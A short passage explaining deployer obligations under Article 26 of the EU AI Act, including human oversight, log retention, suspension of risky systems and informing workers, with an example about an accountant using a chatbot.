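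The European Commission's *Article 26* requires more of deployers of high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. The dates in the table come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, and each is at least a year later than the original date.

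An accountant who asks a chatbot to summarise a client's file is not normally using a high-risk system, so Article 26 would not apply, although data protection law might. Neither article requires an employer to give reasons for its AI use rules. But Article 26 requires more than a written rule for oversight, because the employer must choose someone able to do it and give that person the necessary authority and support.
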